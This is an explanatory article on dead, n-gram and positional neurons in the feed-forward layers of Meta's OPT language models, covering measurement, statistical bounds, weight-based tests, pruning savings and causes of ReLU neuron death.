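# Dead, n-gram and positional neurons in the feed-forward layers of language models

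## How a feed-forward neuron works in the OPT models

Dead, n-gram and positional neurons are three kinds of unit in language models, the neural networks that predict how a text continues. A dead neuron never switches on, even over millions of words of varied text. An n-gram neuron switches on for a particular word or short phrase, and a positional neuron switches on at particular places in the text, regardless of the words there. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) counted all three in OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022. Their work is interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts, and much of it concerns the early layers, which process the input first.

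### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OPT uses the tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and has a vocabulary of 50,272 entries. Common words are single tokens, while rare words are split into several. A token includes the space in front of a word, so "title" has separate entries with and without a space before it, and "Title" is another entry.

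For each vocabulary entry, the model stores an embedding, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The length of this vector is the model's width. At each position in the text, the model starts with the embedding of that position's token and adds other vectors to it step by step. The running total is called the residual stream.

The additions come from a stack of blocks, which most papers call layers. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer (called the MLP layer in many papers), which processes every position separately. The feed-forward layer can therefore respond to earlier words only through information that attention has already brought to the current position. Both layers read the stream and add their results to it. After the last block, the model compares the stream with an output embedding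 for each vocabulary entry and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The blocks therefore have to change the stream at each position from a representation of the current token into a representation of the next one.

### What one neuron adds

Write x for the vector that a feed-forward layer reads at one position. The layer computes

output = W_out · ReLU(W_in · x + b_in) + b_out

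The matrix W_in turns x into a longer hidden vector, and b_in adds a constant to each of its entries. ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative entry with zero and leaves the others unchanged. W_out maps the result back to the width of the stream, and b_out adds another constant vector.

A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden vector. Its input weights are a row of W_in, the vector it compares with x, and its output weights are a column of W_out. The neuron's value is the dot product of x with the input weights, plus the neuron's entry in b_in, or zero if that sum is negative. A matrix times a vector equals the sum of the matrix's columns, each multiplied by the matching entry of the vector, and so the layer's output splits neatly by neuron:

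output = (value of neuron 1 × its output weights) + (value of neuron 2 × its output weights) + … + b_out

A neuron is active when its value is above zero. It then adds its output weights, multiplied by its value, to the residual stream. A neuron at zero adds nothing. The layer also adds the vector b_out at every token, whichever neurons are active.

For example, suppose a toy layer has three neurons and a residual stream of width three, with x = (2, 1, −1) and b_out = 0.

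| Neuron | Input weights | Bias | Sum before ReLU | Value | Output weights | Adds to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −1 | 2 | 2 | (−0.5, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 2) |
| 2 | (−1, 2, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | (3, −2, 1) | nothing |
| 3 | (0, 1, −1) | −1 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |

The layer's output is (−1, 1, 1). If the stream is also (2, 1, −1), adding this output changes it to (1, 2, 0). Neuron 2 has the largest output weights of the three, but they have no effect here because its sum is not above zero. If the first entry of x were 1 instead of 2, the sum would be 0.5 and the neuron would add (1.5, −1, 0.5). A dead neuron also has output weights, but its sum is not above zero for any token in a large dataset.

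### Why single neurons are worth studying

Following work by Nelson Elhage and colleagues in 2021, the final version of *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2024) gives a good reason to study neurons rather than single coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the axes of the stream, and rotating every matrix that reads or writes it to match, would leave the matrix products unchanged (layer normalization, discussed below, disturbs this slightly). The axes are therefore close to arbitrary, and there is little reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything.

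The choice of axes matters for the hidden vector of a feed-forward layer, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and a quarter turn of the axes then gives (0, 1). Applying the quarter turn first gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. If a feature of the text, such as "the current word is *weather*", has its own neuron, ReLU can set it to zero when it is absent, but if two features share a neuron, ReLU cannot set one to zero without the other.

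That makes training more likely to align features with individual neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so the texts that activate them are hard to summarize. Voita and colleagues expect neurons to match single features mainly in the early layers. The patterns there are shallow and few enough for each to have its own neuron, whereas the upper layers have more fine-grained concepts than neurons.

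### The OPT family

OPT (Open Pre-trained Transformers) is a family of language models that Zhang, Roller and colleagues (*OPT*, 2022) built at Meta to roughly match the sizes and performance of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that outsiders could use only through a paid interface. Meta published the weights of every size from 125 million to 66 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and offered the 175-billion-parameter model to researchers on request. The training corpus held roughly 180 billion tokens, predominantly English, and the models process up to 2,048 tokens at a time. The family is convenient for studying scale because the sizes share a design and a training corpus, although learning rates and batch sizes vary.

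| Model | Layers | Width | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| 350M | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| 1.3B | 24 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 196,608 |
| 2.7B | 32 | 2,560 | 10,240 | 327,680 |
| 6.7B | 32 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 524,288 |
| 13B | 40 | 5,120 | 20,480 | 819,200 |
| 30B | 48 | 7,168 | 28,672 | 1,376,256 |
| 66B | 64 | 9,216 | 36,864 | 2,359,296 |

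The layer counts and widths in the table come from Zhang and colleagues. The configuration file of the largest model (Hugging Face, *opt-66b / config.json*) sets 36,864 neurons per layer, four times the width, and the table applies the same factor to every size. A single layer of the 66B model therefore has as many neurons as the whole 125M model.

Meta used ReLU in OPT models of every size. A ReLU neuron often outputs exactly zero, so researchers can distinguish active from inactive neurons without choosing a threshold. Most recent model families use gated neurons instead. The value of a gated neuron is the product of two numbers computed from the residual stream, so it is harder to tell when the neuron is active.

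The Hugging Face code for OPT adds a learned vector to each token's embedding. This vector depends only on the token's position in the text, and each of the 2,048 positions has its own. The first block receives the sum, so a neuron in the first feed-forward layer can respond to a position, such as position 300, as directly as to a word.

The last of the three is the placement of layer normalization. This step shifts and rescales the vector at each position to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. Every OPT model except the 350M one normalizes a copy of the stream as input to each attention or feed-forward layer, then adds the layer's output to the stream unnormalized. The x in the formula above is this normalized copy. The 350M model, which differs from the other sizes in most of the results, normalizes the stream after adding the layer's output.

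### Reading output weights as words

The input side of a neuron is easy to study by running text through the model and recording when the neuron is active. The output weights are harder to study because they are a list of up to 9,216 numbers on axes that have no meaning in themselves. Vocabulary projection makes them interpretable by taking their dot product with the output embedding of every token in the vocabulary and sorting the resulting 50,272 numbers. When the neuron is active, it pushes the residual stream towards predicting tokens with positive numbers and away from predicting those with negative numbers.

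Suppose the toy layer's vocabulary has three words, with output embeddings (1, 0, 0) for "weather", (0, 1, 0) for "school" and (0, 0, 1) for "patterns". Neuron 1, with output weights (−0.5, 0, 1), has a projection of −0.5 on "weather", 0 on "school" and 1 on "patterns". Its value was 2, so it directly lowers the score of "weather" by 1 and raises that of "patterns" by 2. Projections in real models are much smaller. In layer 5 of the 66B model, Voita and colleagues found a neuron that responds to the word "weather" and its variants. Its largest projections are 0.11 on "patterns" and 0.10 on "conditions", both plausible next words.

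Such a number may not match the neuron's effect on the model's actual prediction, for two reasons. The model normalizes the stream once more before comparing it with the output embeddings, which changes the scale. The larger problem is that every later block receives what the neuron wrote and may respond to it, and a neuron in layer 5 of the 66B model has almost sixty blocks after it. The projection gives the direction in which a neuron pushes, but not how much of the push reaches the output, which is largely unknown for early layers.

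OPT also uses the same vectors for its input and output embeddings. The documentation in Hugging Face's *OPT* gives sharing as the default, the 66B configuration file does not switch it off, and the 6.7B file turns it on explicitly. The vector that puts "weather" into the stream at the bottom of the network therefore also scores "weather" as a prediction at the top. When a neuron's output weights have a negative projection on a token, they also point away from the vector that the token added to the stream. Without sharing, the projection would be evidence only about predictions, not about the current word. The 350M model is again a partial exception. Its embeddings have only 512 numbers, and Hugging Face lists a width of 1,024 for the stream, so the model needs one matrix to convert the embeddings on the way in and another on the way out.

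Vocabulary projection is closely tied to an influential account of what feed-forward layers do, which Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021) and developed in a second paper in 2022. On this account, each neuron is an entry in a memory. Its input weights are the key, which matches a pattern in the text, such as a phrase or a topic. Its output weights are the value, and projecting them onto the vocabulary gives a distribution over tokens likely to come next. (This is a different sense of "value" from the neuron's own value, the number that scales the output weights.) The layer finds the keys that match the current text and adds together their values.

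On the key-value account, a neuron's key picks out something in the text, and its value amounts to a set of predictions. Either claim could be false while the other is true. Voita and colleagues think that positional neurons put both in doubt. They also point out that earlier work had looked only at the top of the sorted list, at the tokens a neuron promotes, and they examine the bottom as well.

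### What the 2023 study recorded

To limit computation, Voita and colleagues ran text through each model and recorded only whether each neuron was active at each token, not how large its value was. This record is enough to calculate a neuron's activation frequency (the share of tokens on which it is active) and to collect its triggers (the tokens or short phrases that activate it).

At two bytes per parameter, the 66B model takes about 132 gigabytes, which is too much for one graphics processor (GPU). The GPUs on which Meta trained the 175B model had 80 gigabytes each. The study needed only forward passes, in which text goes through the network once without changing it, and a forward pass uses one layer at a time. The researchers therefore kept the model in ordinary memory and loaded each layer onto the GPU in turn, at roughly two gigabytes per layer for the 66B model. All of the main experiments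 ran on a single GPU, partly to put the method within reach of university groups.

The text came partly from held-out portions of the datasets used to train OPT. Most of the experiments used over 5 million tokens, drawn from Reddit comments, computer code from a dataset called CodeParrot, and three parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text: Wikipedia, HackerNews and DM Mathematics (a set of mathematics questions). The search for dead neurons used over 20 million tokens, because a neuron that looks dead may activate only on a rare word. The extra text came from Wikipedia, DM Mathematics, CodeParrot and four other parts of the Pile: EuroParl (proceedings of the European Parliament), FreeLaw (court opinions), PubMed abstracts and Stack Exchange. Zhang and colleagues had left these four out of OPT's training corpus, so the test for dead neurons also covers kinds of text that were rare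 in the models' training data.

Because the study records only whether a neuron is active, a value of 0.01 counts as much as a value of 10. A neuron that was faintly active on almost everything and strongly active on one word would be recorded as nearly always on, which would hide its strong response to that word. This bias is fairly safe for the study, since it hides specialised neurons and does not produce false ones. The method is also purely observational, so it shows when a neuron is active and in which direction it writes, but not what the model would do without it.

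OPT puts the same special marker at the start of every text, and for many neurons that marker accounts for most of their activations. Voita and colleagues therefore exclude it when identifying which tokens a neuron detects.

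## Dead neurons: how many there are, where, and how sure one can be

Voita and colleagues ran OPT models on 20 million tokens and counted a neuron as dead if it never activated. By this test, a large share of the neurons in the early layers are dead, including more than 70% in some layers of the 66B model. The paper states no other percentages and shows the other layers and model sizes as curves in a chart. Larger models have more dead neurons, all in the first half of the network. The 350M model is the exception, with no dead neurons at any depth.

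A layer of a large model can have a high share of dead neurons and still have more working neurons than a layer of a small one. If exactly 70% of the neurons in a layer of the 66B model are dead, about 11,060 of its 36,864 neurons still activate, while a layer of the 2.7B model has only 10,240 neurons in total.

It is less clear where the dead neurons stop. Voita and colleagues place them in the first half of the network but elsewhere describe the sparse stage as roughly the first third. In the 66B model, the first half is 32 layers and the first third is about 21. Both descriptions would fit if the share of dead neurons shrank gradually over the layers in between.

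Alive neurons activate least often, on average, in the layers with the most dead neurons, and their average activation frequency falls as the models grow. So on a typical token, few neurons are active in a sparse early layer of the 66B model, because most never activate and the rest rarely do.

These two kinds of sparsity don't always occur together. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer model with 32,768 ReLU neurons per layer and counted the neurons that activated at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. In the first layer 13.3% did, compared with 95.6% in the last, which resembles the pattern in OPT. But about 4.1% of the first layer's neurons were active on each token, so the average neuron in use was active on almost a third of all tokens, compared with about 3% in the last layer. So the layer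 with the most unused neurons was also the one whose remaining neurons activated most often, the reverse of OPT. The small batch may explain part of the difference from OPT, since it misses rarely active neurons and leaves mostly frequent ones in the count.

A ReLU model can also be sparse without dead neurons. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) found that most neurons in T5 and other transformers were at zero on any given input, and ruled out dead neurons as the cause.

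### What 20 million silent tokens prove

Suppose that a neuron activates on a share p of all tokens, and that the tokens in the sample are independent draws. The chance that it stays silent on all N of them is (1 − p)^N, which is very close to e^(−pN) when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when pN is about 3. After N silent tokens, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that

p ≤ 3 / N

For 20 million tokens, the bound is one activation per 6.7 million tokens. The sample is large for this field. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), for example, counts a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without an activation. Latents are the units of a separate network that researchers train to break a model's internal vectors into simpler features.

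The bound looks weaker when compared with the size of the training corpus, about 180 billion tokens. A neuron that activated at the highest rate the bound allows would have done so about 27,000 times in one pass through that corpus, which is probably often enough for training to have given it a use.

The bound also applies to one neuron at a time. A neuron with an activation frequency of exactly 1.5 in ten million has a one in twenty chance of staying silent on the sample. If all 36,864 neurons in a layer of the 66B model activated at that rate, about 1,840 would be silent. In a layer with 25,800 dead neurons, more than nine in ten of them must therefore activate more rarely than the bound, if they activate at all.

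All of this assumes that tokens are independent, but words and topics cluster within documents. Suppose that the sample consists of 20,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and that a neuron activates 50 times in any document about falconry and never elsewhere. If one document in 10,000 is about falconry, the neuron is active on one token in 200,000, about 33 times the bound. The sample still has a 14% chance of containing no document about falconry, in which case the neuron never activates on it. For such a neuron, the relevant N is the number of documents, 20,000, and if it stays silent one can conclude only that fewer than about one document in 6,700 activates it.

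Kinds of text missing from the sample are a bigger problem, because a larger sample of the same mixture doesn't add them. The bound applies only to text like the sample, which covers some of the sources in OPT's training corpus. According to Zhang and colleagues, that corpus also included books, news stories, film subtitles, patents and general web pages. A neuron that responds to a stock phrase in patent claims could appear dead in the test even if it was useful throughout training.

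Some evidence suggests that the choice of text matters less than this. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, looked for dead neurons in Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model with gated neurons, on web text, code and mathematics. They found about 5,630 among its 524,288 neurons on each of four datasets, and 99.8% of these were dead on all four. However, they counted a neuron as dead if it had weak activity and almost no share in the training updates, even if it was not silent. One could test OPT directly by splitting the 20 million tokens by source and counting the neurons that activate on only one source. If there are many, text from other sources would probably activate more of the neurons counted as dead. Voita and colleagues published no such split.

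They leave open whether the dead neurons can never activate or respond only to patterns too rare to have appeared in the sample. They think the choice doesn't affect their account of early layers, since a neuron reserved for a very rare pattern would be another example of a neuron dedicated to a single feature. That is a fair point about how features map onto neurons, but the choice does matter for capacity. A layer has a lot of unused room if 70% of its neurons can never activate, but not if those 25,800 neurons detect very rare patterns.

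The neurons may also respond to patterns that are common in other kinds of text but missing from the sample, in which case they are neither dead nor, on those texts, rarely active. While searching for dead neurons, the researchers found some that were active only at the first few positions of a text, so a neuron that almost never activates may still have a function.

### A test from the weights alone

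Layer normalization also makes it possible to find some dead neurons without running the model on text. Where it limits the length of the vector x, the dot product of x with a neuron's input weights has a maximum. If the neuron's bias is negative enough to outweigh that maximum, the neuron cannot activate on any input.

In layer normalization, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives a vector z whose d coordinates have a mean of zero and an average square of one, so their squares add up to d. As *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) sets out, z therefore has a length of exactly √d and is orthogonal to the vector whose entries are all 1. (In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator makes z slightly shorter, which does no harm to the argument.)

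The learned scale s_i and shift t_i then turn each coordinate into x_i = s_i·z_i + t_i. With input weights w and bias b, the neuron's sum is

w·x + b = v·z + c, where v_i = w_i·s_i and c = w·t + b

Both v and c are fixed once training ends, so only z depends on the text. The dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, which makes v·z at most √d·|v|. Since the entries of z add up to zero, subtracting the mean of v from each of its entries leaves v·z unchanged. Writing v′ for the result, which is never longer than v, gives a slightly tighter limit. The neuron can never activate if

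c + √d·|v′| ≤ 0

For example, a neuron might have input weights (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) in a stream of width 4, with a scale of 1 and a shift of 0. The weights have length 1 and mean zero, and √d is 2, so the dot product is at most 2, which it reaches at z = (1, −1, 1, −1). With a bias of −2.5, the neuron's sum is at most −0.5, so the neuron is certainly dead. With a bias of −1.5, the sum can reach 0.5, but the test does not show whether any real text produces a z close enough to (1, −1, 1, −1) to make the sum positive.

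This weakness grows with the width of the model. At the 66B model's width of 9,216, √d is 96, so c must be below −96·|v′| to prove that a neuron is dead. If z pointed in random directions, v·z would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about |v′|, and a c of −5.1·|v′| would be enough to keep the neuron's activation frequency below 1.5 in ten million. Real residual streams do not point in random directions, but the gap between 5 and 96 is wide, so many neurons could be silent on practically all text and still fail the test.

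OPT's training settings also make a proof unlikely for most neurons. Zhang and colleagues drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.006 and started every bias at zero. At width 9,216, a neuron's input weights start with a length of about 0.58. If the normalization's scale is 1 and its shift is 0, the neuron's bias would have to fall below about −55 for the inequality to hold. The optimizer, AdamW, changes each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step, and that rate peaked at 0.00008 for the 66B model. One pass through 180 billion tokens in batches of 2 million takes 90,000 steps, which could move a bias by about 7 at most. The inequality could hold only if the input weights shrank to about an eighth of their initial length, or if the normalization's scale and shift moved far enough from 1 and 0 to make up much of the difference.

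Researchers have used the same reasoning to compress other ReLU networks without changing their output. The algorithm in *Equivalent and Approximate Transformations of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) computes the largest sum each unit can reach over a given range of inputs, and removes the unit if that sum is not above zero. Such methods need a limit on the inputs. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) assumes one, and in a transformer, layer normalization provides it. No one seems to have published a test of this kind on a language model, although it needs only the weights and a few dot products per neuron.

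Searching for text that activates the neuron could settle some of the cases that the inequality leaves open. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) describes a method for adjusting a prompt step by step to raise a chosen neuron's activation while keeping the text fairly natural. The method could be applied to the sum before ReLU to look for inputs that activate an apparently dead neuron, and one success would show that the neuron is alive. Failure would be only weak evidence that it is dead, because the search gives inconsistent results. When the method ran on six neurons of Pythia-12B, another language model, the highest activation it reached varied from 2.4 to 10.2 between runs.

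### What removing dead neurons would save

Removing a neuron deletes its row of W_in, its column of W_out and its bias. In the 66B model, that is 9,216 + 9,216 + 1 = 18,433 parameters per neuron. A layer in which 70% of neurons are dead has about 25,800 of them, so removing them all deletes about 476 million parameters. The four 9,216 by 9,216 attention matrices in the same block are unchanged.

| One block of the 66B model | All neurons | Without the dead 70% |
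|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 36,864 | 11,059 |
| Feed-forward weights | 679 million | 204 million |
| Attention weights | 340 million | 340 million |
| Total weights | 1,019 million | 544 million |
| Memory at two bytes per weight | 2.04 GB | 1.09 GB |

Removing the dead neurons would shrink the block by almost half, but the whole model by only about 0.7%. If 70% of the neurons were dead in all 32 layers of the first half, removing them would save about 15 billion weights, or 23% of the model. The real saving would be smaller, since only some layers reach 70%.

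The smaller model would give exactly the same output on the 20 million recorded tokens, because the removed neurons added nothing to the stream. The risk on new text of the same kind is also small. Under a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised for estimating unseen species, the expected number of silent neurons that the next token would activate is roughly the number of neurons that activated exactly once in the sample, divided by N. Voita and colleagues do not report how many neurons activated exactly once, but the number cannot exceed 11,059, the total number of alive neurons. The pruned layer would therefore miss at most about one activation in every 1,800 tokens, and probably far fewer, since many of the alive neurons must have activated more than once. Clustering within documents makes this estimate less reliable, as it does the 3/N bound.

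Wild and Anderson tried something similar during training. After 50,000 of a million training steps, they listed the neurons that were silent on one batch of 8,192 tokens, about 30% of the total, and held them at zero for the rest of the run. The model was as accurate as one trained without this restriction, whereas performance collapsed when they held a random 30% at zero. This is encouraging, because 8,192 tokens are a much weaker test of silence than 20 million. But the rest of their network had 950,000 steps to adapt, and a finished OPT model would have none.

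Average accuracy on ordinary text is also a poor test of whether OPT's dead neurons can be removed without harm. If some of them detect rare patterns, removing them would worsen predictions only where those patterns occur, and the average would hardly change. A better check would be to run the full model on patents, novels and subtitles and record whether any neuron marked for removal activates.

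## Why so many early neurons stay silent

Voita and colleagues explain dead neurons by the kind of patterns that early layers encode. Another explanation is that training can push a ReLU neuron into a state where it receives no further updates. Architecture may matter too, since the 350M model has no dead neurons and normalizes its residual stream at a different point from the other OPT sizes. These explanations can all be partly right, but they lead to different predictions about which layers and models should have dead neurons.

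### More neurons than patterns

Voita and colleagues explain the dead neurons by comparing the number of concepts a layer encodes with the number of neurons it has. If early layers need only a limited set of shallow patterns, they can dedicate a neuron to each of some patterns and still have neurons left over, whereas later layers encode more concepts than they have neurons. This would explain why dead neurons occur in early layers and why larger models have more of them, since a wider layer has more neurons for the same language. The token detectors in the same layers are evidence that some patterns have dedicated neurons.

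The stock of patterns that early neurons could detect is small if it includes only single tokens. OPT has 50,272 tokens, and the first half of the 66B model has about 1.2 million neurons, more than enough to give each token its own. But those tokens can form 2.5 billion different pairs, and although most never occur, the common ones alone could occupy a great many neurons. The argument that early neurons stay silent because there are too few patterns to detect is stronger if it counts only patterns whose detection improves the model's predictions enough to be worth a neuron.

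A surplus of neurons also doesn't imply silence. Meta's training didn't penalize activity, so spare neurons could have duplicated others or responded weakly to many things. The argument is therefore incomplete without some process that makes neurons with no useful function stop activating altogether.

If a layer leaves neurons unused because it has too many, then a layer with only as many neurons as it used before should use nearly all of them. Wild and Anderson tested this prediction on their six-layer model. In a first run, the first layer used 7,455 of its 32,768 neurons in a batch (22.7%). They then trained a new model in which each layer had only as many neurons as it had used in the first run. The first layer now used 1,364 of its 7,455 neurons (18.2%). The other layers also used about the same fraction as before, and the narrower model performed substantially worse.

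This counts against the simplest form of the argument, in which the number of patterns fixes the number of neurons in use. It doesn't show that the first layer needed its unused neurons, because the researchers narrowed all the layers together, and narrowing the others may have caused the loss of performance. Spare neurons may also be useful only early in training. In the same model, holding the silent neurons at zero from step 50,000 onwards did no harm.

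### How a neuron gets stranded

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss (the model's prediction error) would change if the weight changed slightly. Take a neuron with input weights w, bias b and output weights u. At one token its sum is a = w·x + b, its value is h = max(0, a), and it adds h·u to the stream. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at that token. The loss then changes with h at the rate g·u, and the chain rule gives

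- gradient of w = (g·u)·x if a > 0, and 0 if a < 0
- gradient of b = g·u if a > 0, and 0 if a < 0
- gradient of u = h·g, which is 0 whenever h is 0

The slope of ReLU is undefined at exactly a = 0, where software normally uses 0. The gradient for a batch is the average over its tokens, so a neuron that is silent on every token in the batch gets a gradient of zero for all of its weights, however useful it might become if they changed.

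Neuron 3 of the toy layer shows how a neuron gets into this state. Its input weights are (0, 1, −1) and its bias is −1, so its sum is 1 when x = (2, 1, −1). Suppose that g·u is 2, so a smaller activation would reduce the loss, and that the learning rate is 0.5. Plain gradient descent subtracts 0.5 × 2 × x from the weights and 0.5 × 2 from the bias, which makes them (−2, 0, 0) and −2. The sum for the same token falls by 7, to −6, although a fall of 1 would have silenced the neuron. The size of the fall is the learning rate times g·u times (|x|² + 1). The neuron now activates only when the first entry of x is below −1. If no text produces such an x, the neuron is stranded.

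Neurons can fall silent during training, a problem known as "dying ReLU" that researchers have studied mostly outside language models. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) calls a neuron dead if, during training, it becomes silent on the whole training set and stays silent. *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) lists high learning rates and large negative biases as factors that make the problem worse. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, analysed the training of a single ReLU unit and concluded that the problem can occur whatever the initial weights are.

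A stranded neuron can still recover. Its own weights stop changing, but the embeddings, the attention layers, the blocks below it, and the scale and shift of its layer normalization all keep training. Any of these can change x enough to make the sum positive again. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) concludes that inactive ReLU units are common at individual training steps but rarely stay inactive throughout training.

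Weight decay is the other thing that still acts on a stranded neuron. OPT's optimizer, AdamW, shrinks weights by a small fraction at every step, even when their gradient is zero. If it shrinks the input weights and the bias alike, the sum for any given x gets closer to zero without changing sign, and the neuron stays silent. If it leaves the bias alone, as many training set-ups do, the sum moves towards the bias. A neuron with a positive bias then eventually activates again, while one with a negative bias eventually cannot activate on any input.

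This process is too slow to matter much for OPT. Zhang and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1, so even at the 66B model's peak learning rate, each step shrank a weight by only 8 millionths of its value. After one pass through the corpus, a neuron stuck silent from the very start would still have input weights about half their original length. The test from the weights alone could prove it dead only if they had shrunk to an eighth.

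### Learning rates and the timing of neuron death

Large training steps do not appear to be the main cause, because dead neurons in OPT are more common in the models trained with smaller steps. Meta's peak learning rate was 0.0006 for the 125M model and 0.00008 for the 66B model, which has far more dead neurons.

Relative to the starting size of its neurons' sums, the 125M model takes bigger steps than the 66B model, even though the wider model changes more weights at once. AdamW limits how much each weight can change, and the entries of x have an average size of at most about 1 after normalization, so one step can move a neuron's sum by at most about the learning rate times the width. This limit is 0.46 for the 125M model, almost three times the typical size of the sum at the start of training (0.17). For the 66B model it is 0.74, only 1.3 times the typical starting size (0.58). Actual steps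 move the sum by less because they average over a whole batch.

Wild and Anderson varied the learning rate. The share of first-layer neurons in use at the end of training was 37.4% at a peak rate of 0.001, 24.8% at 0.002, 13.3% at 0.003 and 19.9% at 0.005. The rate affected the share, but the highest rate did not leave the fewest neurons in use. At every rate, the first layer had the lowest share of the six layers.

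The researchers argue that neurons do not die by accident, when an unlucky batch pushes them below the threshold. Few neurons switched off in the first 8,000 steps, which they describe as the period with the highest learning rate, and many did soon afterwards. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the learning rate followed a cosine curve, which falls very slowly at first. If the curve ran over the full million steps, the rate at step 50,000 was still more than 99% of its peak, so the neurons that died soon after step 8,000 did so at almost the same learning rate. The delay does make it unlikely that the first updates killed the neurons, and it fits the researchers' view that silence is tied to the features the layer learns, but large updates could still have played a part.

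*Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity* (Ren and Liu, 2025) found more sudden deaths. It trained small transformers on an artificial language with few enough possible strings to run the models on all of them. A neuron that never activated in this test was certainly dead, which nobody can establish for OPT. Larger models had a smaller proportion of active neurons, and some of their neurons never activated. This sparsity grew in jumps during training, and in the larger models the jumps coincided closely with spikes in the loss. We would expect a spike if an oversized update had killed many neurons at once, but the correlation doesn't show which came first.

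### Which layers lose neurons

The general theory of dying ReLU units does not match OPT, whose dead neurons are near the input. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) cites a proof that deeper randomly initialized networks are more likely to have a completely silent layer. Douglas and Yu trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and found that units tended to be active less often in layers closer to the output.

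Wild and Anderson's model matched the theory before training and showed the opposite pattern afterwards. They compared counts from the first batch of training with counts from a batch at the end.

| Layer | Active in first batch | Switched on by the end | Switched off by the end | Active at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 0.05% | 83.8% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 1.7% | 15.6% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 2.6% | 22.5% | 71.0% |
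| 4 | 89.0% | 4.3% | 20.2% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 88.2% | 8.5% | 10.6% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 87.5% | 12.2% | 3.8% | 95.6% |

In the untrained model, each layer had slightly more silent neurons than the one before. Training then silenced most of the neurons in the first layer and almost none in the last.

The column of neurons that switched on suggests one way in which training itself could favour dead neurons at the bottom. The first feed-forward layer receives only the embeddings and the output of one attention layer, so its input probably changes less during training than that of layer 6, which sits above five more blocks. A stranded neuron in the first layer would then have less chance of recovering. Wild and Anderson mention this possibility, along with the alternative that later layers simply have more use for extra neurons. Recovery can explain only part of the gap, however. The first and last layers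 differ by about 12 percentage points in neurons switched on and by 80 points in neurons switched off. (Some neurons may have switched off and back on between the two batches, which these counts would miss.)

### The 350M model

The 350M model has no dead neurons, and it lacks the neurons that respond to only a few n-grams in the early layers of the other models. The smaller 125M model and the larger 1.3B model both follow the general pattern, so size is not the reason. Voita and colleagues point to the 350M model's different placement of layer normalization.

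This result is hard to explain by the properties of language alone. The 350M model was trained on the same corpus as the others, and its layers have more neurons than those of the 125M model. If a limited stock of shallow patterns were enough to leave neurons silent, the 350M model should have some dead neurons too. The result is equally hard to explain by ReLU alone, because all the OPT models use it.

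The 350M model alone can't show that the placement of normalization causes dead neurons, because it differs from the other models in at least one other way. Its embeddings are only half as wide as its stream, so the features that reach its first layer have only half as many independent directions as the stream's width suggests. This could affect how easily a neuron singles out one token. Meta also trained the model only once, with its own learning rate and batch size. Any of these differences could matter, or they could matter only in combination.

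It is also unclear how normalization would have this effect, since both designs give the feed-forward layer a normalized vector and so limit the length of x in much the same way. The 350M model normalizes the stream itself, so every change to a normalization's scale and shift during training reaches all the layers above it. Stranded neurons might then receive new inputs more often and recover. Voita and colleagues offer no mechanism, and they did not test the effect by training two models that differ only in where they normalize. They could have done so, since they trained small OPT-style models from scratch to study position.

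The 350M model does have positional neurons, so its neurons can respond selectively to a single property of the input, at least when that property is position.

### Forcing neurons to be sparse

Two studies from 2026 produced dead neurons while limiting how many neurons a model uses at once. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) tried to save computation by skipping inactive neurons. They trained models with gated neurons, whose value is the product of two factors. One factor passes through ReLU, so the neuron's value is exactly zero whenever that factor is. They also added an L1 penalty to the loss, equal to a small coefficient times the average absolute value of the neurons.

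The penalty pushes every active neuron towards zero with the same force, however small its value. If a neuron improves predictions too little to offset this push, its value falls until the neuron is silent. It then receives no gradient from the penalty or from anything else that could reactivate it. OPT's training had no such penalty.

In a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 5,632 neurons per layer, the penalty coefficient that Cetin and colleagues recommend reduced the average number of active neurons per token from 911 to 29. More than 30% of the neurons became inactive, most of them within about the first 1,000 of the 30,000 training steps. Stronger penalties made more neurons inactive. Loss rose by less than 2%, from 2.255 to 2.297, and average accuracy on seven question-answering tests barely changed, from 46.4% to 46.2%.

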